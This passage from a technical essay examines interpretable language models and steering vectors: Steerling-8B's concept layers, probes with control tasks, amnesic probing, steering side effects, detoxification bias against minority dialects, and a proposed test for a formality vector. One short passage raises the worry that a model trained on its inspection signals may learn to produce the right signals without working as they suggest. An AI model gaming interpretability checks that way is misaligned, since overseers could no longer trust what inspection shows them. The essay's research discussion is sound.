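L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1))

Here Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts for B tokens, after subtracting their averages, and d is the number of entries in a hidden state. ΨᵀΦ measures how each entry of one part varies with each entry of the other, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares. The penalty is zero when no entry of one part is correlated with any entry of the other.

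Unlike adversarial separation, this method needs no opposing classifier. Guide Labs argues that removing correlations is enough because the output layer is linear. Removing them does reduce double counting in the logits, but the unknown part could still contain sentiment in a nonlinear form, as with the linear erasure methods described earlier.

### When a concept carries more than its name

A known concept can also pick up information that its name doesn't mention, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The logit split would still be correct, and removing the concept would have exactly the predicted effect, but its name would describe only part of what the user removed.

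Leakage can happen because the model also trains to predict words. If small changes in the activation of "praises the food" help it predict casual language, training will encourage those changes. To limit this, the program replaced the predicted activations with the labels, all the time at the start of pretraining and half the time later on. During mid-training, a shorter second phase on 150 billion tokens, it reduced the share to zero, because there are no labels when the model is in use.

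The replacement keeps extra information out of the activations but not out of the concept vectors. If happy customers tend to write casually, a vector that helps predict their words will also make casual words more likely, even with perfect labels. Guide Labs doesn't measure this leakage directly.

The closest test takes the tokens whose logits each concept vector raises most, and Mistral-Small rates how well they match the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. Steerling-8B scores 3.77. In the smaller test model, the score rose to about 3.7 when half of the activations came from labels, but stalled near 2.6 when the labels were phased out early in pretraining. The labels clearly help give the vectors their intended meaning. However, a vector whose top tokens fit its name can still slightly change the logits of hundreds of other tokens in a way that makes the text more casual.

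### How much passes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts with

concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, which leaves 12.4 percent for the residual. The 0.876 combines known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't report them separately, so we can't tell how much of a prediction a person can explain with named concepts. The unknown concepts have no agreed meaning, although someone could try to name them by inspecting the words they make more likely.

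One of the company's experiments suggests that the unknown concepts matter. When the researchers compressed the vectors for these concepts in the smaller model, the concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80.

The measure can also hide large effects that cancel out. For "tender" in the table above, it gives 3.7/4.0, or 0.93. For "dry", the known contributions of −1.2 and 0.9 add up to only −0.3, so the measure gives 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, even though "praises the food" has the largest effect in that column.

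### Steering with the model's own vectors

To steer toward a concept, the program scales its vector to length 1, giving e_c = K_c/‖K_c‖. It adds this to the hidden state of every masked position, at a chosen layer and all layers above it:

h ← h + γ · e_c

The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others, so the program calculates it for each concept:

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

The maximum is the largest increase that one unit of the vector gives to any logit, and τ is the increase the user wants. If τ is 4 and "praises the food" raises "delicious" most, by 0.5 per unit, γ is 8. For a concept whose largest increase is 2 per unit, γ is only 2. The real increase may differ from τ because the program adds the vector at several layers, and later layers transform it. The calculation would be exact if the program added the vector once, just before the output layer.

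To combine several concepts, the program adds their vectors and scales the sum to length 1. To suppress a concept, it uses a negative γ and also lowers the logits of the words the concept makes more likely. It leaves the other words' logits alone, because subtracting the concept from all of them would raise the logits of every word the concept makes less likely. When Guide Labs tried plain subtraction on a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

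The calculation is the same as for an ordinary steering vector, but the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it doesn't need to be estimated after training. Guide Labs expected this to make steering reliable, but after pretraining, steering often failed for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The model had used the vectors only at the top of its layer stack, so adding them lower down gave the layers an input they had never been trained on.

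The company therefore added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with their own concept labels. The program added concept vectors as it would during steering, and training minimised two extra losses. The first, −log k_{c,t}, is low when the added concept becomes active. The second is low when the model gives a high total probability to the concept's characteristic words, those with the highest lift. A word list suits a topic such as landlord law better than it suits formality.

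### Does it work better than a prompt?

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed opening for 128 tokens, and Mistral-Small gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for fluency and coherence. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
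| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Prompting had the best overall score, even though the prompt was just the concept's name and description placed before the opening, and the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions. After mid-training, steering nearly matched that score, but Guide Labs gives no score for prompting the mid-trained model, so we don't know which works better in the final version.

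Separate averages can hide texts that fail on one criterion, as in the tests of style transfer. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the mid-trained model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

To measure the effect of steering practice, the researchers separately trained the pretrained model on another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and web text, with and without the practice phases. The practice raised the quality of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139, but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The practice therefore mainly helped the model write well while the program was steering it.

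*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. A concept score of 0.783 is low on a scale where 1 means that a concept is present only weakly or indirectly, although Nguyen concludes that both scores remained high. Nguyen also argues that prompts are often unreliable and don't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result, but the test didn't compare steering with prompting.

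We can't learn much about style from any of these tests. A random sample of 72 concepts would probably contain none of the 80 tone labels. The tests also used no human judges. Mistral-Small, which had named most of the concepts, checked whether they appeared in the text.

### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Guide Labs compares it with six open models of similar size, which averaged 57.8 percent, about 6 percentage points higher. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

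| | Average | Mathematics word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% |

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their scores come from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. Steerling-8B beats the two weakest, but it would trail both without the word-problem benchmark, which its mid-training data had prepared it for.

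The comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. To measure that effect, Guide Labs trained small left-to-right and diffusion models with and without concepts. It concludes that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. This is plausible, because the concepts make up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

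There is less evidence at large scale. The computation used for the small concept models varied by a factor of about 30, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Its prediction error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. But Guide Labs didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts on the same data, so nobody has directly measured how much the concepts increase prediction error at that size.

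The company's measures of interpretability also improved as the small models used more computation. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than this trend on concept contribution (0.876 against a predicted 0.919) and on the match between vectors and names (3.77 against 3.87). It did better than the trend on the independence penalty (1.55 against 2.19).

More training didn't always help, though. The known and unknown parts became much more correlated in the last third of pretraining. Guide Labs attributes this to a schedule that masked too many tokens while relying less on the true labels. Mid-training partly reversed this increase.

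### Do the concepts explain the choice?

Building in the labels has the advantage of keeping the vocabulary the same across models. Guide Labs points out that sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from a finished model, find different ones when training starts from different random numbers. With Atlas, every new model has the same 33,732 names, so a user can look for the same concept in each. The unknown concepts have no shared names, and even a shared name may carry different unlabelled information in two models.

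The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects to training the activations toward labels at all, arguing that this could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The same concern applies generally to training a model on the signals people use to inspect it, because the model may learn to produce the right signals without working in the way they suggest.

In the table for "The chicken was", removing "praises the food" changes the logits by exactly the amount shown, so the concept does have an effect at the output layer, and the objection is mistaken there. The labels also describe the text rather than the model's reasons, so training rewards the model for recognising food praise, which is a useful skill in itself.

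The objection is stronger for the earlier layers. Suppose the prompt asks for a flattering review, and the lower layers have already selected "tender" for that reason. The top hidden state then strongly favours "tender", and the concept network, which reads it, activates "praises the food". The table would attribute half of the logit to the concept, although the model chose the word because of the request for flattery. Guide Labs accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

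Steering gives some evidence about the earlier layers, because adding the vectors there changes the text. But the model was trained to respond to those vectors, so the change doesn't show that the same layers rely on the concept when no vectors are added.

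## Does successful control show what a representation means?

Suppose a developer extracts a vector from a chat model, adds it to the hidden states and gets more formal restaurant reviews. Calling it "the formality vector" could mean that a probe can detect formality in the hidden states, that the model uses this information when it writes, or that adding the vector changes only formality. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own test. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the best detectors of a concept were often not the best for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative examples in the hidden states explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in steering success.

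### Can a probe read the attribute?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on what the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to separate these two influences. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 tags, so that "chicken" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

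| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

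*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing that helps a probe predict random tags. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes this control task easier, so low selectivity isn't entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much information it takes to transmit the labels and the probe together, so that a probe gains little from memorising.

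Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help the model when inserted elsewhere. Early states help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels. For formality, we could shuffle the labels among reviews on the same topic. A probe that only distinguishes hotel reviews from restaurant reviews would do just as well on the shuffled labels.

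### Does the model use it?

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and observing what the model could no longer do. They applied Iterative Nullspace Projection to BERT's top layer until no linear classifier could predict the property better than a majority guess, then had BERT predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the test below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was high before any removal.

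| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

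When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from BERT's representations, its predictions got far worse than when they removed random directions, so BERT was using information that the removal took away. In some sentences, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". To check that the missing part of speech explained the damage, they supplied the correct part of speech separately and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3 percent, although the retraining itself accounts for a few points.

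A probe could also detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the model had already used it in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, however, the same removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations too, but the evidence is weaker. Removing the information about these relations took out nearly all of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When words were hidden, accuracy was 4.7 percent after either kind of removal.

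Better erasure methods reduce this problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with LEACE and with a simpler projection that removes the difference between class averages. Both passed control tests that Iterative Nullspace Projection failed.

Removing too little can also mislead. In the earlier example with h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the sentiment and n the talk about food, the direction (1, −1) detects sentiment perfectly. Removing it leaves h₁ + h₂ = s + 2n, from which a new probe still predicts the sentiment correctly 69 percent of the time. If the model's behaviour didn't change, we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use sentiment. *Refit the Probe* (2026) calls in its full title for training a new probe and rejects the removal of a single direction as a test of necessity.

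### When a classifier learns something other than its label

Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on restaurant reviews. "Delicious" occurs in 20 percent of the positive reviews and 1 percent of the negative ones, while "comfortable" occurs in 6 percent of the positive reviews and 2 percent of the negative ones. If both kinds of review are equally common, then by Bayes' rule a review with "delicious" is 95 percent likely to be positive, and a review with "comfortable" is 75 percent likely to be.

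Now we use the classifier to make a hotel review more positive. At a guidance strength of 1, it multiplies the odds of "delicious" over "comfortable" by only 1.27, and the higher probabilities that the language model gives to hotel words easily outweigh this. At a strength of 10, the factor is 1.27¹⁰, or about 11, and the review may start to praise the breakfast. The sentiment score rises as intended, but the guidance also adds content about food.

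Steering vectors can pick up the topic of their training examples in the same way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on ten concepts from AXBENCH, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, by drawing about 90 percent of the training examples from one group of topics. A standard vector made from averages shifted toward the topic direction, with which it had a cosine similarity of 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583 but required topic labels. The paper's own method reached 0.543 without topic labels.

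A vector can even partly represent a single word. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector for analogies that contained a component for the word "Imagine", about a tenth as long as the vector itself. At a strength of 1, the model explained an internet protocol with an analogy, but at a strength of 2, "Imagine" dominated the text, which became repetitive. Testing only at the lower strength would not have revealed the problem.

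### What toxicity control did to minority groups

Toxicity control shows the harm such shortcuts can do. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and generating ten samples and keeping the least toxic. Human raters judged the text less toxic with all four methods.

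The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, since a model that gives such text a very low probability will rarely write it. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GeDi raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 before steering to almost 400 at the highest strength shown. Human raters found that the steered models continued tweets in African-American English less well, most often because they changed the subject.

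Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often misjudge it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. They expect sentiment control to have similar effects, because sentiment data are often biased too, but they didn't test this.

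Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found related side effects in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Filtering toxic documents out of its training data made it worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about or by marginalised groups. They also compared Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, with human judgement. In the table, the classifier's figures are the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the human figures are average ratings, so the two dialects can be compared within a column but figures can't be compared across columns.

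| Tweets used as prompts | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The classifier rated text generated from prompts in African-American English as more toxic, but people found no clear difference between the dialects. The human evaluation used 100 samples per setting, which may be too few to detect a small difference.

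Disagreement between the classifier and people also grew as control got stronger. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that the classifier scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 percent of the flagged texts from the most heavily filtered model. Some of this growth would occur even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because fewer of the texts are toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 18 harmless ones. If control leaves only five toxic texts in the 1,000, it flags four or five of them and about 20 harmless ones. Lowering the score further then mostly removes harmless text.

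A small average loss can hide such damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, the loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. A filter that accepts a quarter of all texts can add no more than 0.014 per token to a text of 100 tokens, compared with a total loss of about 2.4 for this model. This would be true even if the filter rejected every text about actresses.

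These experiments used models far smaller than current ones. The closest later evidence is about reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. This suggests that the labelling problem persists, but it doesn't measure the effect of steering a current model.

### Why the steering classifier shouldn't grade the text

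If the classifier that steered the hotel review also grades it, it will count the added talk of breakfast as positive sentiment. This test is circular because it measures how well the program raised the classifier's score and can't show whether the score reflects sentiment. Grading with a new classifier trained on the same labels corrects for errors specific to the first one's training, but both classifiers can learn that "delicious" means positive.

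Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, including the model whose flagged texts often contained the word "gay". When they filtered text during generation, they avoided this overlap by using a separate classifier. But that classifier was also trained on online comments, so the two classifiers could still share some mistakes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses the same circularity in search systems, recommends human annotators as a safeguard.

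The problem also affects language models used as judges. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), steering studies typically rely on a single judge model, sometimes from the same family as the model that supplied the training data. A judge can also give a good score to text that steering has damaged. In toxicity tests on recent small models, *LinEAS* (2025) discounts the low toxicity scores of two competing methods because they had badly damaged the text, and even random sentences would be non-toxic.

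### Different directions with similar effects

An independent judge can show that adding a vector makes text more formal, but not that the vector is the model's only direction for formality. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two numbers, h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to (h₁, h₂) raises the sum by 1, so all three vectors produce the same text, even though the first two are at right angles.

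Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For a small strength α, the logits o change almost linearly with the steering vector v:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ holds the unsteered logits and J describes how the logits respond to each number in the hidden state. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ works exactly like v. Outputs alone can't show which of the two is "the" formality vector.

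The experiments covered five attributes, including formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores from separate classifiers by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. For sentiment in Llama, two methods of extracting a steering vector gave directions with a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar scores. This result is harder to interpret, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

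The experiment shows that different interventions can get similar formality scores from the classifiers while changing the output in other ways. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the next-token logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that a random replacement vector would have moved them further, but the 40.9 shift is almost as large as the one from steering and can't count as no effect.

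In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), training a steering vector repeatedly with different random seeds produced vectors that were not very similar to one another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors added at different layers improved a mathematics model by similar amounts but seemed to work through different mechanisms.

### What else does steering change?

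Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured unintended effects across 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They applied about 50 difference-in-means steering vectors, each at five strengths, and a separate language model rated every text from 1 to 4 on each behaviour. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with 0.007 for random directions.

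One pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Many vectors made the answers more elaborate or more terse, whatever trait they were named for. A formality vector could therefore seem to work partly because longer answers look more formal.

The effects also weren't symmetrical. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the answers express more uncertainty, but steering toward expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a vector's effect passes through the later layers and reading the result with probes. Before any steering, this method correctly predicted in 68 to 78 percent of cases whether a major side effect would be an increase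 or a decrease.

Average results can hide harm to individual texts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that common steering vectors often made results worse on examples that already showed the desired behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma-2 models and found that no method that steers hidden states had a better overall trade-off than prompting.

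### A test for one formality control

A reader could test a claimed formality vector on 100 informal reviews of restaurants, hotels and books, asking the model to rewrite each one.

1. **State the predicted effect.** Before generating anything, write down what should change, such as fewer contractions and less slang, and what should stay the same, such as the verdict and the facts. If only contractions disappear, the vector controls a habit of spelling and the name "formality" is too broad.

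2. **Vary the strength.** Use five strengths from −2 to 2, in units of the recommended strength, and several samples at each. Formality should rise steadily and fall below the unsteered level at negative strengths. If it moves the same way in both directions, the vector is probably disrupting the model. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) found this pattern when adding and removing a "toxicity" direction both lowered toxicity and damaged the proteins. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If they work as well, the direction doesn't matter.

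3. **Hold the content fixed.** List the facts in each review and check them in every rewrite. If formality rises only when facts disappear, the control isn't separate from content. If it works for restaurants but not for books, the vector probably learned something about restaurant reviews.

4. **Use an independent judge.** Ask people to compare pairs of rewrites without knowing which is steered. If the steering classifier reports a gain that people don't see, the program has only raised a score. If a language model has to do most of the judging, check it against people first, and choose one that supplied none of the training data.

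5. **Measure unrelated attributes.** Rate sentiment, length, politeness and fluency as well, and include reviews in different dialects. The table gives invented average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 | +0.44 |
| Favourable verdict | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.12 |

The last column gives the slope of the best-fit straight line, as in the study by Ong and colleagues. This vector controls formality, but it also makes the verdicts harsher. If random vectors don't make them harsher too, the side effect is specific to this vector.

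6. **Remove the direction.** Prompt the model to write formally while removing the direction from its hidden states, then train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe can still read formality, the removal was incomplete, and unchanged text proves nothing. If the new probe fails and the text becomes less formal than after removing random directions, the model was using the information. If the text stays formal, the model didn't need what the probe had read at that layer.

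7. **Compare with a prompt.** Ask the unsteered model to rewrite the reviews formally and keep every fact. Then choose the steering strength that gives the same formality rating and compare the facts and other attributes. If the prompt preserves more, it is the better tool, even if the vector passed the earlier tests. If the vector preserves more, it has a practical advantage, but other directions might work equally well.
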